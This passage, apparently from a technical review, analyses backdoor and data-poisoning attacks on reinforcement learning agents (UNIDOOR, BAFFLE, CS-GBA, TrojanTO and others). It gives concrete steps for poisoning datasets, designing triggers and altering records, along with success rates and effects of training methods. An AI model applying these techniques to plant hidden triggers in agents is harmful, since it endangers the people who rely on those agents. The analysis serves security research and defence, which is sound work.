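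With one backdoor, UNIDOOR had the best combined score in 11 of the 13 combinations. TW was slightly better on Pendulum and TrojDRL on Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot. UNIDOOR's main advantage was consistency. On MountainCar, TW's bonus of 10 gave 100% attack success but cut benign return to 50%, while UNIDOOR's success rate was 72.6%. In Predator-prey with DDPG, the same bonus was so small that TW's attack succeeded only 20.5% of the time, compared with 78.2% for UNIDOOR.

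The comparison doesn't show that UNIDOOR beats the rival attacks as designed. It ran BadRL, for example, without its choice of states or its tuned trigger. UNIDOOR may also need to alter much more data than the Atari attacks did. In a test on the Gym tasks, it performed about equally well whether the adversary altered every 16th step or every 64th, but even the lower rate is 1.6% of steps, about 60 times TrojDRL's rate on Atari.

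Some of the triggers were also poorly chosen. One trigger for the spacecraft sets the sensor on its left leg to 0, which means the leg isn't touching the ground. The sensor normally reads 0 throughout a flight, so an agent can't fire its right engine at every such reading and still land well, whatever reward the adversary uses.

### What does each component contribute?

Ma and colleagues removed the components one at a time. The table shows attack success averaged over single-backdoor and multi-backdoor designs, with benign return in brackets.

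| Version | Gym tasks | Multi-agent games | PyBullet robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 85.5% (97.5%) | 53.3% (94.4%) | 88.8% (89.7%) |
| No running averages | 86.2% (96.3%) | 26.6% (97.7%) | 89.2% (81.0%) |
| No initial pause | 85.4% (97.5%) | 17.4% (100%) | 91.0% (94.4%) |
| No changed actions | 84.3% (95.3%) | 9.5% (100%) | 42.1% (77.8%) |
| No adjustment of c | 40.2% (98.6%) | 2.9% (99.4%) | 1.1% (98.6%) |

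Changing the action made little difference on the Gym tasks, most of which have discrete actions. It made a large difference in the games and on the robots, as expected from the probability calculation. The 42.1% that remained on the robots is far more than random torques would give, perhaps because real agents often push a joint to its limit.

Adjusting c had the largest effect, but the robot results exaggerate the benefit. TrojDRL, which uses fixed rewards, succeeded about 97% of the time on the same robots, so the fixed c in this test was evidently far too small. UNIDOOR's advantage over TrojDRL on these robots was a better benign return, 90% on average compared with 72%.

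Removing the pause raised benign return in the games and on the robots, and in the games the attack almost disappeared. This doesn't fit the reason for the pause, because if the backdoor took over early training without it, benign return should have fallen. A possible explanation is that the adversary uses the pause to set the first value of c, and starts from a worse value without it.

### Several backdoors in one agent

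An agent can have several backdoors, each with its own trigger and target action. In one design, the spacecraft agent has a trigger for each of its four actions, so an adversary who switched between them could in principle steer it. Ma and colleagues measured the damage only while holding a single trigger on. In CartPole, the agent normally balanced the pole for 495 steps, but dropped it after about 10 when the trigger made it push constantly left or constantly right.

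The adversary plants several backdoors by altering transitions for each trigger in turn, so each trigger gets a smaller share of the altered transitions. UNIDOOR's average success hardly changed on the Gym tasks, going from 87% with one backdoor to 84% with several. It fell from 93% to 84% on the robots and from 76% to 31% in the multi-agent games. The worst case was WorldCom with DDPG, where success fell from 97.6% to 4.9%.

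In WorldCom with MADDPG, the success rate was 50%, the benign return was 100% and the combined score was 66.7%. The researchers appear to calculate the combined score separately for each run. If so, every run must have had a success rate of about 50% to produce these figures. The agents may have learned one of their two triggers and ignored the other.

### Adding a backdoor to a trained agent

UNIDOOR also works less well when the adversary starts with an agent someone else has trained. On the six Gym tasks, it then succeeded 74.5% of the time with one backdoor and 68.8% with several. Ma and colleagues attribute the weaker results to a loss of plasticity, meaning that a trained network adapts less readily to something new. On Bipedal Walker, the success rate and the combined score were both 33.3% for a single backdoor, which suggests the attack worked fully in a third of the runs and failed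 completely in the rest.

They report that with one backdoor, success was 10.5 percentage points lower in an already trained agent than in training from scratch, but 1.1 points higher with several. They conclude that having several backdoors is a bigger obstacle than the loss of plasticity. However, they compared the six Gym tasks with an average that also includes the games and robots. On the same six tasks, success in the trained agent was about 12 points lower with one backdoor and 15 points lower with several. Going from one backdoor to several lowered success by only 3 points in training from scratch and 6 points in a trained agent, so the loss of plasticity seems to be the bigger obstacle on these tasks.

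### Searching for a reward or calculating it

Unlike SleeperNets and Q-Incept, UNIDOOR doesn't estimate the values of states or actions. Its adversary needs rough estimates of the task's best and worst scores and of how long training will last, as well as a way to show the agent the trigger and watch its response. On the Gym tasks, a 20% error in the best score or in the expected training times made little difference.

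Testing the agent's response is harder, because an adversary who can only edit finished records can't do it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, but also describe their assumptions as less restrictive than those of earlier attacks. TrojDRL's weak adversary needs no feedback on how well the backdoor is working.

SleeperNets proves that the best policy under the altered data meets both of the adversary's aims, and Q-Incept has similar theorems for an idealised version of the attack. UNIDOOR has no such proof, and its search ends with a single fixed c. If a task combined the survival task with the two-route task, there might be no suitable value of c. Relabelling might still make the attack work, because many recorded target actions would then lead to survival, but Ma and colleagues don't analyse such a case.

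The proofs don't show what a real network will learn, though. In the Highway Merge runs where SleeperNets failed with c = 5, an adversary using UNIDOOR's monitoring would have noticed the failure and raised c. The two methods could be combined, using SleeperNets to cancel the later rewards and UNIDOOR's monitoring to set c. Ma and colleagues didn't originally compare UNIDOOR with SleeperNets, but they later tested both attacks on the same tasks in *Angel or Demon*, with changed actions added to each.

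## Can a recorded dataset carry the backdoor?

UNIDOOR's adversary adjusts its false rewards while watching the agent learn. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains only on a fixed file of recorded transitions, without acting in its environment. An adversary who publishes such a file can alter it only once, without seeing the training or knowing which algorithm the user will choose.

### Learning from a fixed file

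Offline learning suits tasks where practice is slow, expensive or dangerous, such as rescue work. The agent learns from transitions that other policies produced, and researchers often share these transitions. D4RL, a widely used public collection, includes a file of a million transitions from Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run forward as fast as possible.

An adversary tampering with a fixed dataset can write any action into a record, so it avoids the usual problem of waiting for the agent to try a rare one. But it gets no feedback, so it can't later correct false rewards that are too small or a trigger that is too faint.

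### How BAFFLE finds and stores bad actions

*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack designed for this situation. When the trigger appears, the agent is meant to take whatever action most harms its own performance in its current state, rather than one fixed target action.

It is hard for the adversary to know which bad action to teach the agent. The adversary could add the trigger to a state and lower the reward for the good action recorded there, but this would only teach the agent to avoid that action, not which bad action to take instead. Searching the file for actions with low rewards doesn't work well either, because the policies that produced the data were mostly reasonable, so even their worst actions may not be very bad.

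Gong and colleagues therefore train a second agent on the same file, with its objective reversed so that it seeks the lowest possible return. The attack then has three steps:

1. The adversary picks 10% of the transitions at random and asks the failing agent what it would do in each of those states.
2. It adds the trigger to the state, replaces the recorded action with the failing agent's action, and sets the reward to a value higher than 75% of the rewards in the file.
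3. It puts the altered transitions back in place of the originals and publishes the file.

Reversing the objective works better offline than it would online. A robot learning online to fail would fall over at once and never learn how to fail later in a run, whereas the recorded dataset already contains states from every stage. On Half-Cheetah, the best ordinary agent scored 4,706 and the failing agent −374.

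The adversary could have used the highest reward in the file, but many very high rewards might attract attention. The triggers are also modest. On the robots, the adversary sets three velocity readings to their median values, and in a driving task it puts a white 4-by-4-pixel patch in the corner of a 48-by-48-pixel camera image.

### Results with nine algorithms

Gong and colleagues poisoned datasets for three simulated robots and the driving task, then trained agents on each dataset with nine offline algorithms. Without the trigger, the agents lost 3.4% of their performance on average. The largest average loss was 9.6%, on Hopper.

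On a scale where the failing agent's return counts as zero, the agents lost 63.2% of their performance on Hopper, 53.9% on Half-Cheetah, 64.7% on the walking robot Walker2D and 47.4% in the driving task when the trigger stayed on for 20 steps in a row. In the robot tasks, 20 steps are only 2% of a full episode, so most of the loss must have come after the trigger ended, probably because the robot had fallen or was badly off balance. When the 20 steps were spread evenly over the episode, the agents lost only 12.9% to 28.3%.

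The trigger alone doesn't explain these losses. When it appeared on one step in every 20, unpoisoned agents lost 3.3% and poisoned agents lost 27.4%.

The driving result is weaker than its average suggests, because several of the agents could barely drive even without the trigger. Three agents drove well without it, with returns of 400 to 420. With the trigger present, their returns fell by 35.5%, 36.1% and 9.1%.

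One of the nine algorithms, behavioural cloning, ignores rewards and learns to copy the recorded actions. Its agents still lost 59.9% on average. The high rewards can't have contributed to that loss, so for this algorithm the attack works entirely by replacing the actions.

### What fine-tuning does to the backdoor

A cautious user might train the agent further on data from a more trusted source. Gong and colleagues tested this using the original versions of the transitions they had replaced, for a tenth of the initial training time. With the trigger present, the agents' performance rose by 3.4% on Hopper, 8.1% on Half-Cheetah and 1.2% in the driving task, and fell by 0.9% on Walker2D. The extra training barely affected the backdoor, probably because the clean transitions never contain the trigger and so don't train the agent to respond to it differently.

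### Is BAFFLE transition tampering?

In *Angel or Demon*, Ma and colleagues class both BAFFLE and BACKDOORL as policy combination. The grouping makes sense because both attacks train a policy that fails on purpose and aim to produce an agent that switches to it when the trigger appears. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that they took the idea for BAFFLE from BACKDOORL.

BACKDOORL's adversary trains the final agent, while BAFFLE's adversary supplies only altered transitions with false rewards, and the user's own algorithm trains the agent on them. This makes BAFFLE much closer to transition tampering as Ma and colleagues define it. The main difference from transition tampering is that BAFFLE ties the trigger to a different action in each state, so researchers measure lost return instead of an attack success rate.

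### Why cautious algorithms resist

An offline agent can't try an action to see what happens. If its network overestimates the value of an action missing from the dataset, nothing corrects the mistake, and the agent may choose that action as a result. Many offline algorithms are therefore designed to rely less on actions that are rare in the data. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers their estimated values. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) chooses only among actions similar to the recorded ones, and implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns without estimating values for unseen actions.

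This caution can also hinder poisoning. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that if the adversary stores an extreme action with a high reward, the algorithm may lower that action's value so much that the agent never picks it.

CQL's penalty shows how this can happen, and why the protection is incomplete. For each record, CQL adds a term to the quantity it minimises:

α · [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ]

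The sum runs over the possible actions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If two actions have equal estimates, the penalty pushes the recorded one up by 0.5α and the other down by 0.5α. The recorded action in a poisoned record is the bad one, so the penalty pushes its estimate up. But if 5% of the records are poisoned and the network can't yet tell triggered states from clean ones, 19 clean records push the bad action down for every poisoned one that pushes it up. Once the network recognises the trigger, it can treat triggered states separately, and the penalty then favours the bad action in those states.

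BAFFLE's results are consistent with this partial resistance. When the trigger was on for 20 steps, average performance fell by 49.5% for CQL agents, 53.0% for IQL and 56.5% for BCQ, compared with 61% to 66% for four of the other algorithms. An offline version of soft actor-critic had the smallest drop, 44.0%, but its agents had learned little, so their performance was already low without the trigger.

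### How CS-GBA gets past the caution

Zhao and colleagues alter only 5% of the transitions, half the share that BAFFLE alters, and choose each part of the altered record to suit a cautious algorithm.

They start by training their own Q-network on the clean file. With it they compute the size of each transition's temporal-difference error, which SpecDRL also uses to choose steps:

| r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) |

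The adversary alters the 5% of transitions with the largest errors, on the theory that these transitions most influence what the agent learns. This criterion differs from BadRL's attack value, which measures how much harm the target action would do.

To create the trigger, the adversary finds a state variable that normally varies with others, sets it to its 95th percentile, and leaves the others unchanged. The value is ordinary enough to pass a check on that variable alone, but the combination is unusual. For example, a robot's body might appear to be moving fast while its legs hardly swing.

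To find a bad action, the adversary changes the recorded action in a few small steps, each in the direction that lowers its estimated value fastest. The result is worse than the original but still resembles other actions in the dataset, so the algorithm is less likely to discount it.

According to the paper's text, the adversary then records the maximum reward, but the paper's algorithm uses the 75th percentile, as BAFFLE does. Both values are within the normal range of rewards.

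### One record, before and after

An imaginary robot has one motor, whose torque can be anything from −1 to 1, and its state consists of its tilt, forward speed and leg speed. The adversary's network estimates that the recorded action is worth 12 and that the best action in the next state is worth 14. With γ = 0.9 and a recorded reward of 1.5, the error is 1.5 + 0.9 × 14 − 12 = 2.1. If that is among the largest 5% of errors in the file, the adversary alters the record.

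Forward speed normally rises and falls with leg speed, and its 95th percentile is 2.6, so the adversary replaces the true forward speed with 2.6. For the action, suppose each extra unit of torque adds 2 to the estimated value. With a step size of 0.1, each step reduces the torque by 0.2, so three steps lower it from 0.4 to −0.2. The 75th percentile of the rewards is 2.0.

| Field | Before | After |
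|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Forward speed | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Leg speed | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Torque (the action) | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Reward | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Next state (tilt, forward speed, leg speed) | 0.1, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.1, 1.1, 1.3 |

If the trigger doesn't change the network's estimates, the new action is worth 12 − 0.6 × 2 = 10.8, but the altered record makes it appear to be worth 2.0 + 0.9 × 14 = 14.6. Only 0.5 of that difference comes from the higher reward. Most of it arises because the adversary leaves the next state unchanged, so the bad action is credited with the state the good action led to. Q-Incept's relabelled actions work the same way.

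One weakness of CS-GBA is that it ignores the sign of the error when picking transitions, so it also picks records that turned out worse than expected. If the outcome in the example had been 2.1 below the estimate, the altered record would have made the bad action look worth 12 − 2.1 + 0.5 = 10.4. That is less than the ordinary action's 12, so the agent would learn from the record to avoid the bad action. Zhao and colleagues don't test the two kinds of record separately.

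A user who compared neighbouring records could notice the change, because the altered record starts at a forward speed of 2.6, while the record before it ends at 1.0 and the robot is back at 1.1 one step later.

### CS-GBA's results by algorithm

Zhao and colleagues compared CS-GBA at a 5% budget with their own run of BAFFLE at 10%. The table gives agents' returns under CS-GBA, with those under BAFFLE in brackets. Lower returns when the trigger is present mean a stronger attack.

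| Task | Algorithm | No trigger | Trigger every 10 steps | Trigger every 50 steps | Trigger for 20 steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | CQL | 3,430 (3,402) | 452 (1,336) | 3,176 (3,345) | 1,791 (2,175) |
| Walker2D | IQL | 1,429 (1,227) | 141 (511) | 1,061 (1,064) | 829 (825) |
| Walker2D | BCQ | 2,035 (2,052) | 372 (1,081) | 1,518 (1,969) | 1,169 (2,015) |
| Half-Cheetah | CQL | 4,726 (4,695) | 2,873 (2,944) | 4,266 (4,338) | 4,371 (4,576) |
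| Half-Cheetah | IQL | 4,672 (4,641) | 2,395 (3,367) | 3,826 (4,240) | 4,467 (4,527) |
| Half-Cheetah | BCQ | 4,607 (4,591) | 3,288 (3,569) | 4,272 (4,348) | 4,425 (4,484) |
| Hopper | CQL | 1,941 (951) | 33 (29) | 1,930 (1,020) | 1,256 (786) |
| Hopper | IQL | 1,057 (1,006) | 35 (37) | 997 (979) | 826 (865) |
| Hopper | BCQ | 2,174 (2,157) | 1,139 (2,043) | 2,060 (2,361) | 1,872 (1,784) |

CS-GBA's results are most convincing on Walker2D with frequent triggers, where all three kinds of agent lost more than 80% of their return and caution gave them little protection. When the trigger appeared only every 50 steps, CQL agents lost 10% or less on every task. On Hopper, BAFFLE halved the CQL agent's return even without the trigger, so a user would probably have rejected that agent, while CS-GBA seems to have left performance without the trigger intact.

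The comparison with BAFFLE is less reliable when the trigger stays on longer. On Half-Cheetah, with the trigger on for 20 steps, Gong and colleagues reported returns of 1,710 for CQL, 1,586 for IQL and 2,025 for BCQ. Zhao and colleagues later reported returns above 4,400 for all three agents under the same attack. By the original figures, BAFFLE did far more damage than CS-GBA in that setting. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference or report how much their results varied between training runs.

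They also don't report how an unpoisoned agent reacts to the trigger. A false speed reading on every tenth step could unbalance a robot that has no backdoor. Another of their tests partly addresses this by keeping the trigger and the budget but picking the transitions at random. The CQL agent on Walker2D still earned 2,972 with the trigger on every tenth step, so the trigger alone probably does little harm on that task. On Hopper, the score in the same test fell from 1,989 to 1,031, and the trigger itself could account for much of that loss.

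This test is also the best evidence for choosing transitions by their error, since doing so lowered the return on Walker2D from 2,972 to 452. The other two components had mixed effects. Using BAFFLE's method of finding bad actions weakened the attack on Walker2D, raising the triggered return to 994, but strengthened it on Half-Cheetah, lowering the triggered return from 2,873 to 2,281. When the trigger appeared on every 20th step on Walker2D, the attack did slightly more damage with either BAFFLE's trigger or its actions than with CS-GBA's own.

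Doubling the budget to 10% strengthened the attack on Walker2D but cut the agent's ordinary return from 3,430 to 2,382. The transitions with the largest errors may also be the ones the agent most needs for its real task.

### Models that predict actions from whole trajectories

Some offline models, such as the Decision Transformer, learn to predict actions without estimating values. A Decision Transformer takes about 20 consecutive steps of a recorded episode and learns to predict the next action. Its input at each step includes the state, the previous actions and the return-to-go, which is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode. Training minimises the difference between the predicted and the recorded action. After deployment, the user asks for a high return, and the model predicts the actions that usually went with such a return in the data.

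A false reward has a different effect here. Suppose three steps earned rewards of 1, 2 and 3, so the returns-to-go were 6, 5 and 3. If the adversary raises the second reward to 4, the returns-to-go become 8, 7 and 3. The model still learns to reproduce the same three actions, but associates the first two with higher returns. This might make those actions somewhat more likely when the user asks for a high return, but it doesn't make the model rank one action above another, because training never compares their values.

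*TrojanTO* tested this on Walker2D with several false rewards for the target action. Neither attack success nor normal performance changed much. That action, maximum torque on every joint, is easy to teach, so the test might have missed a small benefit from the rewards. But the result agrees with what happened to behavioural cloning under BAFFLE.

An adversary can still plant a backdoor in such a model by changing the actions in the dataset. The same researchers altered 10% of the trajectories in two files, adding a trigger and writing the target action into the records. When the target was the maximum torque on every joint, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on Half-Cheetah and 99.3% on Walker2D. With a target of zero torque, the rates were 77.7% and 11.0%. In another test with 10% of trajectories poisoned, apparently with the same maximum torque but a different trigger, the rates were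 only 9.3% and 0%. The adversary would have no way of finding out how well the attack works before publishing the file.

Part of the difficulty is that the model takes a sequence as input. If every state in a poisoned trajectory contains the trigger, the model learns to respond to a long run of triggered states. But after deployment, the adversary may show the trigger only once, after a run of ordinary states.

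TrojanTO avoids this by changing the trained model instead of the published file. The adversary downloads the model and collects 10 trajectories, favouring long ones because they are more likely to show successful play. The adversary then copies each batch of training data, adds the trigger to a single state in the copy, and trains the model to produce the target action at that state and its usual actions on the clean batch. For the first half of this training, the adversary alternates between adjusting the model and adjusting the trigger to suit it.

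Averaged over six tasks, three kinds of trajectory model and three target actions, TrojanTO succeeded 71.9% of the time and kept 91.4% of normal performance. For BAFFLE, adapted to teach a fixed action, the figures were 36.9% and 79.2%. *TrojanTO* reports a poisoning rate of 0.3%, compared with 10% for BAFFLE, but the two rates measure different things. TrojanTO's rate is the adversary's 10 trajectories divided by the size of an average dataset, which the adversary never alters, whereas BAFFLE has to influence a training run that it doesn't control.

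Ma and colleagues cite TrojanTO as an example of transition tampering. It alters transitions but uses no backdoor rewards, and the user receives a finished model. BAFFLE fits their definition better in this respect.

TrojanTO was also easier to remove than BAFFLE. In a test on Half-Cheetah, further training on 10 clean trajectories brought the attack's success rate close to zero and kept the robot's normal performance. This may be because the adversary planted the backdoor in a short round of further training, which another short round could largely undo. The two studies also measured different things. Under TrojanTO's measure, an attack succeeds only if every part of the action is close to the target. After the clean training, the model's triggered actions still stayed near the target, so a robot could still stumble when the trigger appeared even if the attack no longer counted as a success.

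## How do the attacks compare, and how far do the results carry?

The main attacks differ most in how they choose the false reward, and each choice has its own requirements and weakness. In the table, "guarantee" means a proof that the best policy under the altered data takes the target action in every triggered state and still does the intended task as well as possible.

| Attack | What it alters | How it sets the reward | Extra knowledge needed | Guarantee | Main weakness |
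|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | States and rewards; optionally forces actions | Fixed at +1 or −1 | None | None | Fails when the target action loses too much later reward |
| BadRL | States and rewards; optionally forces actions | Fixed at the task's smallest positive reward, or its negative | A copy of the task; gradients to tune the trigger | None for the rewards it uses | Depends heavily on the tuned trigger |
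| SleeperNets | States and rewards, after the episode | Computed to cancel later rewards | The complete episode | Yes, if rewards have no limits | Very large rewards that clipping removes |
| Q-Incept | States, rewards and relabelled actions, after the episode | The largest or smallest reward seen so far | The complete episode; estimates of action values | Yes, for an idealised version, even with limited rewards | Poor value estimates when training is short |
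| UNIDOOR | States and rewards; some actions | Searches for a suitable size during training | Feedback on both tasks | None | Has to test the agent as it learns |
| BAFFLE | States, actions and rewards in a dataset | Fixed above 75% of the recorded rewards | A failing agent trained on the same data | None | No feedback once the dataset is published |

The guarantees don't predict how often an attack will succeed on a real network, which depends heavily on the conditions of the test.

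### One attack, many scores

Researchers have retested TrojDRL more often than any other attack. In its original tests on Atari games, agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues confirmed this on Breakout and Q*bert, but measured only 57.2% on Highway Merge. When they later limited rewards to their normal range for the Q-Incept tests, TrojDRL scored 0% to 6% on the two hardest tasks. The table compares the two sets of tests, with the maximum poisoning rate in brackets.

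| Task | TrojDRL, unlimited rewards | TrojDRL, limited rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 99.8% (0.03%) | 99.3% (0.1%) |
| Q*bert | 98.4% (0.03%) | 22.5% (0.3%) |
| Safety Car | 86.7% (0.5%) | 54.0% (0.1%) |
| Highway Merge | 57.2% (0.5%) | 1.2% (10%) |
| CAGE-2 | Not tested | 5.6% (1%) |

In the later tests on Q*bert and Highway Merge, the adversary did far worse even though it could alter ten to twenty times as large a share of the steps. Other conditions also changed between the tests. In Breakout, for example, the target action was "move right" in the earlier test and "stand still" in the later one. But Rathbun and colleagues also ran TrojDRL on Q*bert with and without limits at the same poisoning rate, and its success fell sharply with the limits. Without them, TrojDRL and SleeperNets recorded rewards ranging from −5 to +6 in a game whose true rewards range from 0 to 1.

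### Why the scores don't form a ranking

Three research groups have compared TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets, and each ranked a different one first. Rathbun and colleagues used tasks such as Highway Merge. *Angel or Demon* (Ma and colleagues) used nine simulated tasks, three of them with robots. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested the attacks on a real wheeled robot.

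| Comparison | TrojDRL | BadRL | SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge, Rathbun and colleagues | 57.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Three simulated robots, Ma and colleagues | 97.4% | 2.5% | 49.3% |
| Real wheeled robot, Huang and colleagues | 34.5% | 57.0% | 21.3% |

All of these agents learned with PPO, so the choice of algorithm can't explain the reversals, but the settings explain some of them. Rathbun and colleagues tried several reward settings for SleeperNets and reported the best. Ma and colleagues used the same setting on every task, with c = 5 and only half of the later reward subtracted. That setting had also worked poorly in the original Car Racing tests. They also removed BadRL's tuned trigger and let every attack change actions. BadRL may score so low on the robots because the smallest positive reward can be close to zero in a task where the reward differs slightly at every step.

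Attack success also depends on the learning algorithm. When Huang and colleagues replaced PPO with TRPO, TrojDRL's success rose from 34.5% to 43.9%, while SleeperNets' fell from 21.3% to 11.9%.

Poisoning rates are just as hard to compare. Huang and colleagues altered 5% of the steps, 200 times TrojDRL's original rate of 0.025%. But 5% of their 200 rounds of 2,048 steps is about 20,000 steps, almost exactly as many as TrojDRL altered. A low rate is also weak evidence that an attack is easy to carry out. An adversary who reads whole episodes and relabels actions needs more access than one who can change only states and rewards, but may need to alter fewer steps.

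Even the success rates measure different things. Rathbun and colleagues average the probability of the target action over all triggered observations, while Huang and colleagues count the trials in which the robot carries out the target behaviour. If the target is turning right, a robot that turned right on 80% of the triggered steps could score 80% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

Many of the averages also come from a few training runs. TrojDRL's 57.2% on Highway Merge is the mean of three runs with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, which gives a standard error of about 17 points. A difference of 10 points between two such results means very little. Tests that change one component within a single study, such as the one in which Q-Incept nearly stopped working without relabelling, are more informative.

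### What makes a task hard to backdoor?

For attacks that change only states and rewards, the main obstacle is L, the later reward the agent loses by taking the target action. L is small in Breakout, where one wrong step rarely matters. Similarly, Rathbun and colleagues suggest that Safety Car was fairly easy to backdoor because the car accelerates weakly.

A higher discount factor γ increases L, the discounted future reward an agent loses by taking an action that ends the episode. If surviving earns 1 on every later step, L rises from 9 with γ = 0.9 to 99 with γ = 0.99, while an adversary limited to rewards between 0 and 1 can still offer at most 1. If only ten more steps remain, L is about 9.5 even with γ = 0.99, so the same action is much easier to teach near the end of a fixed-length episode.

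Narrow reward limits and episodes that end on failure both make a task harder to backdoor. Narrow limits alone don't prevent an attack, since TrojDRL still succeeded 99.3% of the time in Breakout with limited rewards. Highway Merge has both features, along with a target action that hurts the agent's performance.

The number of possible actions also affects attack success. When Ma and colleagues added backdoors to already trained agents, success averaged 73.6% on four classic control tasks but only 17.8% on the robots. Three of the four control tasks have only two or three possible actions.

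### Do common training methods help or hinder the adversary?

Developers often add methods that preserve a network's plasticity, its ability to keep learning new things. Most tests of backdoors leave these methods out. Ma and colleagues tested seven of them:

- Shrink & Perturb makes all the weights slightly smaller and adds a little random noise.
- Weight clipping keeps every weight within a fixed range.
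- ReDo resets neurons that have become nearly inactive.
- Spectral normalisation limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input.
- Weight decay penalises large weights.
- Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the network.
- Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights that still work well after small changes.

They tested each method, and an agent with none of them, on 47 backdoor tasks, each consisting of one or more triggers and target actions in one of the nine simulated tasks. Four attacks (TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR), two stages at which the attack could begin and three random seeds brought the number of cases to 9,024. Tests of five combinations of methods added 5,640, for a total of 14,664. The adversary could alter at most 0.4% of the steps.

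When the adversary attacked during the agent's first training, most methods made little difference. Layer normalisation had the largest effect, reducing the average success rate by about 9% of its original value. The effects were larger when the adversary added the backdoor to a trained agent. The table gives those results, averaged over the four attacks. The physics tasks are Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker.

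| Method | Success, classic control | Success, physics tasks | Success, robots | Benign return, robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 23.4% | 17.8% | 74.5% |
| Shrink & Perturb | 72.6% | 19.5% | 10.8% | 51.6% |
| Weight clipping | 60.4% | 27.6% | 9.6% | 54.4% |
| Spectral normalisation | 63.1% | 24.3% | 15.7% | 56.5% |
| Weight decay | 72.0% | 25.1% | 16.3% | 61.1% |
| Layer normalisation | 72.9% | 17.8% | 12.5% | 56.8% |
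| ReDo | 73.6% | 21.3% | 15.2% | 60.5% |
| SAM | 68.4% | 29.5% | 32.6% | 81.4% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that SAM makes backdoors more dangerous and the other six methods weaken them. The robot results fit this well, since SAM raised attack success from 17.8% to 32.6% and every other method reduced it. The other methods also reduced the poisoned agents' benign return by 13 to 23 points, but hardly affected agents trained without poisoning. A developer who checked an agent's ordinary performance would therefore be more likely to reject a poisoned one.

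The conclusion is less certain for the other tasks. SAM reduced success on the classic tasks, and the average success rate over all nine tasks rose only from about 44% to 48%. Most of the gain on the robot tasks came from TrojDRL, whose success rate rose from 34.4% to 77.8%. UNIDOOR's rose from 26.4% to 38.4%, while SleeperNets' fell from 9.9% to 8.2%.

Weight clipping slightly raised the average attack success on the physics tasks. Ma and colleagues tested it more closely against TrojDRL, using five clipping ranges. Attack success rose from 18.4% to between 23.8% and 31.1%, while benign return, which measures the agent's ordinary performance, fell from 100% to between 83% and 91%. They describe this result as mitigation, but clipping made the backdoor more reliable.

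Their claim that a tuned trigger protects BadRL from weight clipping is also doubtful. Their figures for BadRL with weight clipping and an untuned trigger are identical to those for Shrink & Perturb in their main results, so they may have copied the wrong row.

A smaller test on two multi-agent games, using UNIDOOR and algorithms other than PPO, partly reversed the pattern. Layer normalisation cut attack success from 50–67% to 1–21% when the adversary attacked during initial training, but had almost no effect on attacks against already trained agents. SAM again helped the adversary against trained agents, raising success by 6 to 20 percentage points.

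### Three explanations for the effects

Ma and colleagues explain these results with three mechanisms, the first of which they call activation pathway disruption. In the networks they inspected, the backdoor relied on a few unusually large weights. Weight clipping cuts these weights down, while Shrink & Perturb and ReDo disturb them more gently. The network then has to rebuild both the backdoor and its ordinary behaviour, which compete for the same weights. A newly initialised network has small weights and can rebuild quickly, which would explain why clipping mattered less during the first training.

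The second mechanism, representation space compression, makes the backdoor share more weights with the ordinary task. Ma and colleagues compared the gradients from 64 states, one of which contained the trigger. With no added method, the triggered state's gradient was almost at right angles to the others, so learning the backdoor and learning the task barely affected each other. With spectral normalisation, the gradients pointed in nearly the same direction. The backdoor then depended on many weights that the task also needed, so ordinary training kept disturbing it.

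The name is a little confusing because the measure, effective rank, goes up. It counts the directions a layer uses, allowing for how strongly the layer uses each one. A layer that uses two directions with strengths of 3 and 1 has an effective rank of about 1.75, while one that uses both equally has an effective rank of 2. Spectral normalisation, weight decay and layer normalisation all raised effective rank.

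This explanation is hard to reconcile with BadRL, where the adversary gets better results by tuning the trigger so that the two sets of gradients align. Alignment may help only if the shared weights stabilize, but the experiments don't test that condition separately. The gradient comparison also shows only a single typical case.

The third mechanism, backdoor gradient amplification, explains SAM's effect. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the network is from meeting the algorithm's objective. SAM moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Steeply curved directions produce a larger gradient after the move, so SAM updates the weights more in those directions.

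Ma and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that SAM multiplies a backdoor transition's effect in the backdoor direction by

1 + ρ · λ · ‖r‖² / ‖g‖³

Here λ is the curvature in that direction, g is the full gradient and r is the part that comes from ordinary learning. With ρ = 0.01, λ = 100, ‖g‖ = 1 and ‖r‖ = 0.8, the factor is 1.64. With λ = 1, it is only about 1.006. SAM therefore strengthens the backdoor if the loss curves sharply in the backdoor's direction and the network is still learning its task.

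The proof assumes that all backdoor transitions push the weights in exactly the same direction and that this direction's curvature is separate from that of ordinary learning. The proof also covers only one update, so it doesn't show that the backdoor will be stronger at the end of training. The lower success rates on the classic tasks suggest that other effects can outweigh the amplification.

### Combining the methods

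SAM had its largest effect in combination with other methods. On the robots, weight clipping, spectral normalisation and SAM together raised attack success to 41.8% and benign return to 91.5%. Ma and colleagues suggest that clipping makes room for the backdoor, spectral normalisation spreads it over more weights and SAM then stabilises it. But the same combination did not make the attacks more successful on the classic and physics tasks.

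They also propose predicting how dangerous a combination is from how differently its methods affect the network. For the three combinations with SAM, their difference scores were 9.4, 17.4 and 18.6, and the attack success rates were 36.8%, 41.7% and 41.8%. Three points are too few to establish a rule, especially since the last two success rates are almost the same.

### A sharper loss landscape

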